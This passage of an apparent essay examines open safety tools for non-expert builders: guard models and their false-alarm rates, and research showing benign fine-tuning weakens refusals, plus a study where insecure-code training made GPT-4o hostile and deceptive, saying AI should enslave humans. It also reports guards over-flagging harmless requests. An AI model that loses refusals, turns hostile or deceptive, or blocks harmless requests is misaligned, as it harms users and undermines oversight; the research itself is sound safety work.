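The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts that presented the least important factors as the most important and vice versa. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the group that saw the correct charts. About two thirds of all respondents gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

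People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The relationship was modest and had striking exceptions. One participant with two months' experience was worried by the ages, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with the scrambled charts.

Several of the eleven trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". This is the review assumption from the user's side. If each user takes a tool's popularity as a sign that others have checked it, the tool could easily become very popular without anyone having checked it.

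In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners try IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, two free toolkits for finding and reducing unfair treatment of groups. The practitioners averaged five years of programming experience and three of machine learning. They had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Their task was to build a model that identifies pupils who need extra tutoring, using records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools.

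Nine participants identified sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such attributes. This often fails, because a model can infer the same information from other columns, such as which courses a pupil takes. None of the seven considered this. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most participants pasted in example code, and only one tried to reason about whether the chosen measure of fairness suited the problem.

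Copying a good encryption example is usually fine because everyone wants the same thing from encryption, but a fairness example reflects someone else's decision about which groups matter and which errors are worst. AIF360 offered more than 71 measures of bias, and no single default would suit every school and bank. The participants had only about half an hour with the toolkits before writing code, so the study shows only how people start out with such tools. But the shortcuts may persist. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem at work, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for handling one.

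The toolkits' documentation tends to assume that users have the power to change important design decisions. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies, and found that most were for technical workers and treated them as having this power. Many urged these workers to consult the people the system would affect, but gave little guidance on how to find or involve them, or on how to deal with a manager who is pressing to launch. A contractor installing a chatbot at a clinic might have no say over the launch date, in which case even a perfect understanding of the toolkit would not help much.

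### How practitioners test language models

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed twelve practitioners whose job was to check whether systems built on language models demeaned social groups, portrayed them unfavourably or ignored them. Eight worked at large companies. The practitioners knew about a range of public datasets, tests and tools, including Meta's Llama Guard, but no more than two of the twelve used any one public tool.

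Every participant had turned down public tools that didn't fit the system they were testing, and many had built their own tests from private data instead. Several had found mislabelled examples in public datasets. One described having to work out what score from a tool would indicate a problem. Half were uncomfortable with public tests because a model might have seen the questions in training, in which case a good score means little. Openness itself creates this last problem, since publishing a test lets developers train on it, deliberately or by accident.

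Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, and Harvey and colleagues don't claim they do. But the specialists they interviewed often refused to use a tool, whereas the practitioners in the earlier studies, who were new to their tools, tended to accept what the tools offered. Perhaps one of the main benefits of expertise is recognising when a tool doesn't fit.

Experts don't always use the safeguards they recommend. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, and compared the safeguards they recommended for language models with the ones they used. Nearly all of them suggested having the model look up relevant documents before answering, which should reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing it. Some suggested fine-tuning for the same purpose, but none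 had tried it.

The tests can also miss what matters in a particular system. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate sets of hostile prompts for finding weaknesses in models. They conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and who the user is. For example, a public set of such prompts might include hundreds of requests for bomb recipes but no messages from a patient who plays down a fever to avoid bothering the doctor.

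### How an open guard model works

A guard model is a language model that classifies text according to a written policy. Llama Guard comes with a standard list of hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm, which builders can edit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model from 2025, leaves the policy to the builder and reasons about it before giving a verdict. A clinic could use one like this:

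1. Someone at the clinic writes a policy, for example that the chatbot may repeat the dose printed in a leaflet but must not tell a patient to change it.
2. When a patient sends a message, the clinic's software passes the policy and the message to the guard model.
3. The guard returns a verdict, usually whether the text breaks the policy and which rule it breaks.
4. If the message passes, the chatbot drafts an answer, and the guard checks that too.
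5. The clinic's software then sends the answer, blocks it or alerts a member of staff.

The clinic can change its rules by editing a document, without training anything, and can run the guard on its own machines. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes an open guard that offers finer control, letting the builder choose which categories count as unsafe and how sensitive the guard should be. It supports 119 languages and dialects, which should help with the shortage of filters for languages other than English, though it may not perform well in all of them.

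*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five guard models with adjustable policies, and found them "far from reliable" at applying rules they had just read. They struggled most when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined a new concept. The clinic's policy would do both if someone added "unless the nurse has approved the change" and defined approval. Results improved when the models checked the rules one at a time.

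A guard can fail by letting through something forbidden or by flagging something harmless. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured the rate of the second error, the false-positive rate, for many guard models. In one set of harmless legal examples, the original Llama Guard flagged none and Llama Guard 2 flagged all of them. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 82.5%, the smaller one 62.5%, and Llama Guard 4 87.5%. The results for individual types of example are all multiples of a tenth, so there were probably only a few examples of each type, and these rates would not carry over to a clinic. But a developer who replaced the original with Llama Guard 2 could have gone from no false alarms to having every harmless request flagged. The original's score of zero does not show that it is the best of these guards, since a guard that never flags anything would also score zero.

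Even a much better guard produces many false alarms when real violations are rare. In an invented example, the clinic's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a month, and 50 of them break the policy. A guard that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages will catch 45 violations and miss 5. It will also flag about 498 of the 9,950 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. If the clinic makes the guard less sensitive, so that it catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, false alarms fall to about 100 but missed violations rise to 15. Neither setting is right for every clinic, and a false alarm can harm a patient if it blocks a message describing chest pain.

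*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in commercial products, with stronger security often making systems less usable. The researchers all work for Enkrypt AI, which makes one of the products they compared, so their ranking deserves more suspicion than their general finding about the trade-off.

### What the builder still has to decide

Someone has to write a safety tool's policy, choose its sensitivity and decide what happens after an alarm. Writing the first version of the policy may be easier than refining it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers made their own content filters by labelling examples, writing rules or describing to a language model what to remove. Describing it to the model worked best, but people had trouble refining their filters with all three methods. A guard for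 a clinic needs a lot of refining, because the first draft of its policy will not anticipate what patients actually write.

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) found that people who wrote guard policies in a structured format considered the work intuitive and produced usable rules for a range of risks. But they largely overlooked the fields for the policy's version, the kind of reply to give and the error to raise when someone breaks a rule. The paper says that software developers can easily add these later, which is probably true in a company that has software developers. At a small clinic, the person who writes the policy may also have to build the software, and a guard can correctly detect an emergency without anyone having decided whom it should alert.

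Better methods can make some of these decisions easier without making them for the builder. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a procedure in which the builder sets the highest acceptable rate of missed attacks. It then searches for guard instructions that let through as many harmless messages as possible while staying under that limit, and provides a statistical guarantee based on a limited number of test cases. This improves on guessing, but the builder still has to pick the limit, and the guarantee is only reliable if the test cases resemble the messages that arrive later. The overall rate at which harmless messages pass can also hide differences between groups, as the paper acknowledges. For example, that rate could be high even if the guard blocks harmless messages from non-native speakers far more often than those from native speakers.

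For some policies, no guard can be perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard can block everything forbidden and allow everything else if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard is such an algorithm, because running it on a text and seeing whether it blocks the text shows whether the text breaks the policy.

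Some clear policies fail this test. A builder might forbid a coding assistant from writing a program that runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can identify all such programs. The paper stresses that the result does not show how often guards make mistakes in practice. The errors a clinic is likely to see, such as misreading "unless the nurse has approved the change", come mostly from the weaknesses of current models.

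### The case for open safety tools

In November 2024, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco to discuss what builders need. In the paper that came out of the meeting, François and colleagues argue that open models need open safety tools more than hosted models do. Companies that sell access to hosted models usually include some protection, such as filters on inputs and outputs, but people who download an open-weight model have to find and install it themselves.

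The participants also think builders get more control from open tools, which stay the same until the builder changes them. Builders can often get more information from an open model too. Some hosted services return only a verdict, while access to a model's internal scores lets builders see how close each decision was and measure how the error rates change as the threshold moves. Builders need this information to choose between the two settings in the clinic example, but they also have to know how to use it.

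François and colleagues admit that many safety tools duplicate each other or don't work together, which makes them slower and more expensive to adopt. They want to lower these barriers, partly because developers often have little reason to spend money on safety beyond fear for their reputation.

The encryption results support this part of their case, since good documentation and simple interfaces made a large difference there. The results on fairness toolkits and public tests suggest that making the tools easier to install won't be enough. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a more ambitious effort by the Singapore government's technology agency, which tested two public-facing chatbots against risks specific to their uses and then began building two central services, one for safety tests and one for guardrails. Product teams can still set up their own, but the central services keep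 tests and policies up to date and provide continuing support. A small clinic has no such agency to help it, so it could download the same guard as a government department and still get much less protection.

### Partial safety and bad deployments

A tool that makes a system somewhat safer might persuade someone to launch it before it is safe enough. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley" problem. They were writing about work that makes powerful AI systems follow their developers' intentions, but the reasoning also applies to a chatbot.

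Suppose the chatbot is worth 10 to the clinic, and a serious failure would do 100 worth of harm, 20 to the clinic through complaints and lawsuits and 80 to patients. With a 60% chance of failure, the clinic expects to lose 12 and gain 10, so it leaves the chatbot off. A free guard that halves the chance of failure to 30% cuts the clinic's expected loss to 6, so the clinic turns the chatbot on. The total expected harm is now 30 and the benefit is still 10, so the clinic and patients together are worse off by 20 on average, even though the guard works as promised.

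In general, if the benefit is *b*, the harm from a failure is *h* and the builder bears a share *s* of that harm, the builder launches when the chance of failure is below *b*/(*sh*), here 50%. Launching is worthwhile for everyone combined only when the chance is below *b*/*h*, here 10%. The valley is the range between those figures, where the builder launches even though the expected total harm exceeds the benefit. A guard that cut the clinic's chance of failure to 5% would make launching worthwhile for everyone combined. This example leaves out any benefit to patients from the chatbot, which would make the valley narrower.

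The objection depends on what the builder would otherwise have done. If the clinic would have launched without a guard even at a 40% chance of failure, a guard that halved the risk would have cut the expected harm from 40 to 20. Open safety tools therefore do the most good among builders who would have gone ahead anyway, and the most damage among those who would have held back because of the risk. Many people have put unprotected Ollama servers on the internet, so the first group certainly exists, but nobody seems to have counted the second.

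Guest and colleagues describe a related problem, a false sense of security, in which people think a system is safer than it is. It needs a different remedy. Making the clinic pay for all the harm it causes would close the valley, because the clinic would then face the same calculation as everyone else. But that wouldn't stop a clinic that believed the chance of failure was 5% when it was 30%. The evidence for this sort of mistake is quite good. In one study, some developers misjudged their own encryption code, and in another, some data scientists would have deployed a model after seeing scrambled charts. But neither study compared people who had a safety tool with people who had none, so the studies can't show how many additional deployments such tools cause.

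The Columbia participants recognised the danger too. François and colleagues list "inappropriate deployments" among the harms they want to prevent, meaning the use of systems that are immature or whose behaviour people have misunderstood. They cite speech-to-text tools that put invented medical treatments and racial remarks into patients' records as an example of how quickly new risks appear.

Guest and colleagues propose licences for risky deployments and limits on how many organisations can launch dangerous systems on their own, but these would be hard to apply to thousands of people using a free download. Two of their other proposals seem more practical. Outside auditors could check whether a system is as safe as its builder believes, and builders could keep the ability to change or withdraw it when problems appear, as a clinic can by switching off its own chatbot.

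Toolkits could also do more to discourage false confidence. Deng and colleagues recommend warnings that appear when someone is about to make a common mistake, such as deleting the sex column and assuming the model is now fair. Similarly, a guard could stay off until the builder has entered an emergency contact. That would annoy people who were only experimenting, but it would catch the omission while someone could still fix it.

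### Tools for censors

The second objection is that methods for controlling what a model says work equally well for people who want to suppress the truth. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that methods designed to prevent harmful output are also useful for censorship and manipulation, and links them to possible and actual cases of misuse. It says the danger is more urgent because people are quickly coming to rely on AI for information while politics in many places is becoming more authoritarian.

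Some guard models classify text according to an editable policy. Someone could replace a rule against self-harm instructions with a rule against criticising the president, and the model would apply the new rule just as it did the old one. The Columbia participants value this flexibility because it lets communities set rules that suit their own language and culture, but nobody has found a way to offer it only to communities with good intentions.

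The objection is a weaker reason to withhold guard models than it first looks, though, because a government that wants to censor a chatbot can train its own classifier or instruct an ordinary language model, as the 37 non-programmers did. Keeping guard models closed would probably inconvenience a clinic or a volunteer-run forum more than a ministry. The objection is stronger against research that makes control of models much more precise or much harder to notice, because the published method might let a censor do something new.

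Well-meaning developers can also block permissible information by accident. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that withholding such information may stop people from recognising a danger, finding a remedy or challenging a bad policy. For instance, a clinic that sets its guard to block all discussion of overdoses may also block a parent asking whether a child has swallowed too much paracetamol. The clinic can discover this by regularly reading a sample of blocked messages, provided that it keeps them and gives someone time to review them.

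## Fine-tuning kits: what well-meaning builders do to a model's safety training

A guard model checks a chatbot from outside, but many builders rely mainly on the safety training already in the model they downloaded. Whether that training still works when the chatbot goes online depends on how they modify the model before then.

Suppose the clinic downloads a chat model that usually refuses dangerous requests. Someone turns the after-care leaflets into a few thousand questions and answers and fine-tunes the model on them overnight with a standard recipe. In testing, the model answers questions about stitches in the clinic's own style, so the clinic puts it online. The leaflets contained nothing harmful and nobody meant to weaken the model's safety training, yet the new model may help with requests that the original refused.

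The training objective makes this less mysterious. If *qᵢ* is a question from the leaflets and *aᵢ* is its answer, the recipe adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ −log *p*(*aᵢ* | *qᵢ*)

Here *p*(*aᵢ* | *qᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives answer *aᵢ* to question *qᵢ*. The sum contains only the clinic's examples. No term rewards the model for refusing to help a poisoner, so training does not penalize an adjustment that improves the answers about stitches but weakens refusals.

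### The first measurements

Much of the research on this problem goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the worst.

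They then trained two models on harmless public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about pictures. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, following the official recipe, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, where customers upload examples and never see the weights. Each training run went through the data once.

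| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open weights) | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model. Someone trying to remove safety training can do it far more thoroughly, but these increases came from data that anyone might choose for a helpful assistant. The safety training seemed most vulnerable on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a clinic that checked only medical questions would probably miss those failures.

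Openness can't be the cause, because the hosted model's rate rose by more than the open one's, but it does affect who can fix the problem afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a later hosted model, GPT-4o-mini, on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service. Its answers became less harmful, and a safety evaluation appeared in the log. OpenAI had evidently added some protection, which every customer then got automatically. Nobody can add such protection to the copies of Llama 2 that people already have.

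The two studies used different models and different tests, so the comparison is imperfect. Hosted protection also interfered with the research. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for political persuasion, and the researchers had to finish without those questions. A conscientious customer who tests a model's refusals could have the same problem.

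### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. An answer will therefore probably continue as it opens, with a refusal after "I'm sorry" or help after "Sure". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traces part of the weakness to safety training that mainly affects those opening tokens. The clinic's leaflet answers all start by helping, so training on them plausibly shifts the model's openings from refusal back toward help.

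A calculation with invented figures shows why the depth of safety training matters. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 99% of harmful requests and completes 90% of the harmful answers it begins. It then gives a harmful answer to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of those requests. If fine-tuning reduces the refusing openings to 80%, the rate rises to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. With deeper safety training, the model might break off half of the harmful answers it begins, and the rate after the same fine-tuning would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

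*SafeCOMM* (2025) found this pattern in three models fine-tuned on telecommunications material. When the models responded to harmful requests, their first few token choices differed clearly from those of a version without safety training, but later choices quickly became much the same. This can produce answers that begin "I cannot, but" and then help.

Releasers might be able to make safety training affect more of an answer than its opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the safety training and measured how strongly it discouraged each token of an unsafe answer. The average effect on the 20th to 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The change made the models more resistant to attacks that get past the opening words, but their resistance to later fine-tuning would need a separate test.

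Another explanation is forgetting. Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats refusal as one of the skills a model can lose. Models in that study became less safe after training on school mathematics, sentiment labelling or programming. Fraser and colleagues found more direct support by having a model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then training it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training it on the original answers in the same way. The harm seems to come more from new material in the answers than from the training process itself.

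Fine-tuning data may do more damage when it resembles the original safety data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so to test this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did the safety training themselves. They ranked safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of a later task. They then trained one copy of the model on the 5,000 most similar examples, another on the 5,000 least similar and a third on a random 5,000. All three copies started with a harmfulness rate of about 7%. After further training on the Alpaca dataset, the rates were 45% for the most similar, 40% for the least similar and 41% for the random selection.

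Overlap made a difference of five points in a rise of more than thirty, so it doesn't explain most of the damage. The gap widened to about ten points when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. With only 1,000 safety examples to start from, the random selection did worst of the three, which the theory doesn't predict. The amount of safety data seems to have mattered at least as much as overlap. A copy trained on the full set of about 7,700 examples ended at 32%.

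Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping safety data confidential, because an attacker could otherwise choose training data to match it. This complicates open release, since careful builders would need the safety data to check whether their own training data overlaps with it.

Newer models can keep their safety training almost intact after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three open-weight models on a cleaned-up version of Alpaca. On one set of harmful requests, the average harm score afterwards was between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. Safety weakened much more when the training data paired helpful answers with harmless requests that the model initially tended to refuse. A content filter flagged none of these examples. *Safety Offset Learning* attributes the weakening to the model learning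 to answer where it used to refuse, and in some conditions extending this to requests it should still refuse.

The researchers built that data for the purpose, so it isn't clear how often real data resembles it. A clinic might produce something similar by accident, though. A cautious model might refuse medical questions about overdoses or self-harm, so the clinic would have good reason to train it to answer them.

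Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. They tracked the weights during training and found them moving steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. Most of this movement came early, when the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1 even though the movement had slowed. A builder who tested the model only early in training could therefore badly overestimate how safe the finished model is.

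### How far to trust a before-and-after test

The obvious precaution is to test the model before and after fine-tuning. How much such a test can show depends partly on the number of questions. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, the worst kind of answer went from 18 of the 330 requests to 105. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the standard error, a measure of how far chance in the choice of requests might move the result, is

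√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

That gives 1.25 percentage points for the rate before training and 2.56 for the rate after. To get the standard error of the difference, square the two figures, add them and take the square root:

√(1.25² + 2.56²) ≈ 2.85

The measured rise was about 26 points. A 95% interval extends about 5.6 points (1.96 standard errors) either side, so the true rise is probably between 21 and 32 points. This calculation treats the two tests as independent, but both used the same requests, so it probably overstates the uncertainty a little.

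A clinic is unlikely to write 330 harmful requests. If it wrote 40, and the model failed on 2 before fine-tuning and 6 afterwards, its failure rate would rise by 10 points, with a margin of error of 13 points. Failures would have tripled, but the clinic still couldn't be confident that anything had changed. With 400 requests and the same rates, the margin would be about 4 points.

This arithmetic covers only the choice of requests. Fraser and colleagues tested other sources of chance by fine-tuning small models from Meta and Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. Harmfulness rose in every combination, but the size of the rise was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

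Even a single model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, because word choice in most chatbots is partly random. When the researchers asked one fine-tuned Llama for insults aimed at Asian students, it produced a reprimand in one run and xenophobic abuse in another. A builder who tested that request once might have seen only the reprimand.

Checks on a model's general quality won't reveal the problem either. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on harmless question-and-answer data raised one speech model's compliance with harmful requests by 53 points, while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by about 5. Another model's accuracy rose slightly. The clinic's morning trial, in which someone asks about stitches and gets a good answer, tests only general quality.

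### Fine-tuned models that people have shared

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Builders who download these models inherit any changes to their safety training.

The way they chose their sample calls for some caution. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 versions that people had made of four popular small models. A keyword filter left 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety. The researchers then used a language model to classify those descriptions, and found that 1,067 documented the model's task but only 147 documented anything about safety, which could include the deliberate removal of refusals. They chose a varied panel by hand, mostly from the better-documented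 models, and included some that their makers had intended to be unsafe. They compared twelve models with the two safety-trained originals, and later added a few larger ones.

Nobody can estimate the share of public fine-tunes that are unsafe from a panel like that, as Han and Takahashi say. The low number of safety notes is only weak evidence about the skill assumption, because a builder may test a model without writing up the results.

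On a 100-point safety scale, the eight models in the Llama group scored an average of 4.9 points below the original. One of the eight was Meta's own earlier version, from before the model was trained to follow instructions, and the other seven averaged a drop of 3.1 points. The four Qwen models were on average 0.7 points safer than their original, but they refused many more harmless requests and lost 20 points on the scale that measures this. For a clinic, that could be worse than the Llama group's drop in safety, since most patients ask harmless questions.

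Makers' descriptions of their models were a poor guide to safety. One Llama model fine-tuned on a content-safety dataset scored 14 points lower for safety than the original, while another whose description didn't mention safety scored 6 points higher. A model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower. Perhaps the removal hadn't worked well, or perhaps the scale doesn't measure something important. The scoring was also noisy, since the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them.

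Fine-tuning, then, does not always destroy safety training. Qi and colleagues found large losses in the models of 2023, *Safety Offset Learning* found almost no loss when newer models were fine-tuned on ordinary data, and some of the public models became safer while others became less safe. A builder can't tell in advance which result to expect. This is a serious problem for the built-in safety assumption, because people who don't understand safety training are the least likely to check.

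### Data the builder can't judge

The leaflets in the clinic example were correct, but training data can also contain flaws that a layperson wouldn't notice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such flaws by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer contained a security hole that no comment pointed out.

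As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also changed in ways unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none from the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

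Models trained in a similar way on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. An assistant that adds security holes without telling the user looks malicious, and a model trained on its answers seems to learn to be malicious as well as to write insecure code.

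This undermines the skill assumption. A self-taught programmer might train an assistant on code from the internet without being able to recognise the security holes in it. Labelling the insecure code as a teaching example might prevent the wider damage, but the programmer would have to know it was insecure. Testing whether the model refuses openly harmful requests wouldn't help much, because these models typically still do. Stopping the training early didn't look promising either, because the trained skill and the misalignment didn't develop in clearly separate stages.

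The clinic should worry about this somewhat less. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, at rates of up to 40% when they include risky financial and sporting advice. But those datasets consisted entirely of bad advice, and most were synthetic. In one study, a model trained on incorrect data written by people also became broadly misaligned, but much of the misalignment came with incoherent answers, which a builder would be more likely to notice. A few outdated leaflets among thousands of good ones would probably do more harm through their outdated advice than by making the model broadly misaligned.

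### What a kit could do by default

Most of the known remedies require a builder to know that there is a problem. A kit could apply several of them automatically.

Qi and colleagues suggested that open training software could mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the builder's data. They tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without safety examples, fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples, the rate after fine-tuning was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The differences among these three rates are well within sampling error, and all three are still about four times the original rate.

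The benefit of adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data varies a lot with the task. Hsiung and colleagues tested this on the copy that had the full set of safety training, with safety examples making up about 3% of the data. When they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, the safety examples lowered its harmfulness rate from 32% to 22% and its usefulness score from 5.96 to 5.66. On a collection of chat messages and summaries, harmfulness fell from 30% to 3% with no measurable loss of usefulness. A second method, which ties the safety examples to a trigger, lowered harmfulness on Alpaca to 4%, but usefulness fell to 5.26.

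Gentler training settings are another possible default. Qi and colleagues found that the damage generally increased when they used smaller batches of examples and raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, from the official 0.00002 to 0.00005. A hobbyist whose graphics card has little memory may well choose small batches without knowing this. But every Llama result in the earlier table came from the official settings, so they reduce the damage at best. A kit could also penalise changes to the opening tokens, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes.

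Many kits offer a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on, or adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, studied image generators whose developers had suppressed unsafe content, and found that this protection often weakened after training on harmless pictures. Most of the stronger protection methods held up better with adapters than with full fine-tuning, while the weak methods failed with both. Adapters don't solve the problem for language models. Fraser and colleagues used them for the small Meta and Mistral models, which still became more harmful after training on the original Alpaca and Dolly answers.

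Testing would be fairly easy to automate. The software could give the model a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones before and after training, then warn the builder if either result had clearly worsened. The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The main drawbacks would be the extra computing time and the false confidence that passing might give, particularly when the training data resembles Betley and colleagues'.

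The last option is to repair the model afterwards. Several methods estimate which change in the weights accounts for the original safety training and add some of it back. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models to sort news stories by topic. The models then refused only 9% and 4% of the requests in one set of harmful requests. The repair raised both figures to 100% and changed accuracy at sorting news by only one point. An older method, RESTA, reduced one model's accuracy from 86% to 69%. The low refusal rates may exaggerate the danger, though, because a model that has learned to reply with a news category could fail to refuse a harmful request without helping the person who made it.

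Han and Takahashi tested RESTA, SafetyLock and their own patch, the Safety Direction Adapter, on the eight public models in the Llama group. SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. The table gives the average change in points. A minus sign in the middle column means the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

| Repair | Safety | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
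|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

Han and Takahashi designed the method that scored highest on safety, and RESTA matched it on the average of all their measures. The zero for general ability means little, because these small models scored only 7 out of 100 before the repair. On a group of much larger Qwen models, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered scores on harmless requests by 7.6 points and on ability by 2.5. Three of the eight Llama models were also worse overall after the patch, so a kit that applied one like it would still need to test the result.

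The patch suits inexperienced builders in other ways. Computing it takes a minute or two on a single graphics card and only has to be done once for each original model. Anyone who fine-tunes that model can then load the same file, which a releaser could supply with the weights. But Han and Takahashi are hesitant about publishing such files freely, because people could misuse them to weaken safeguards.

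Builders can switch off any default they don't want. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences for open models could require fine-tuned versions to pass set safety checks before release, but they acknowledge that this would be difficult to enforce. Defaults would do more to help builders who have never heard of the problem, and there are many of them. By January 2026, people had published 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B alone, and 617 adapters for it. If the most popular training software added safety examples automatically, most new versions might get some protection, but they would also share any gaps in those examples, such as missing languages.

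## OpenClaw: an agent framework in the hands of non-experts

A builder's mistake with an agent framework can delete files, lose money or expose passwords, whereas a chatbot that no longer refuses some harmful requests can still only write text. OpenClaw is the obvious framework to study because it is open and extremely popular, and many of its users had never run a server before.

OpenClaw is a free program that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its central gateway passes each message to a language model, along with earlier conversation and stored notes. The model replies or calls a tool, which might run a command on the computer, open a web page or send an email. A clinic manager could text it to move Thursday's appointments to Friday, and it could change the calendar and write to the patients.

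Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) trace its renaming and growth in *ASTELD*. The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. Within four days it had gained 60,000 stars, roughly the equivalent of "likes", on GitHub. On 3 March it became the site's most-starred software project, with 250,829.

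### The creator's warning

Steinberger wrote early in 2026 that the project wasn't finished and that "most non-techies should not install this." Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes this warning and shows that the installer also displayed stern warnings. Cruz thinks most users clicked through them.

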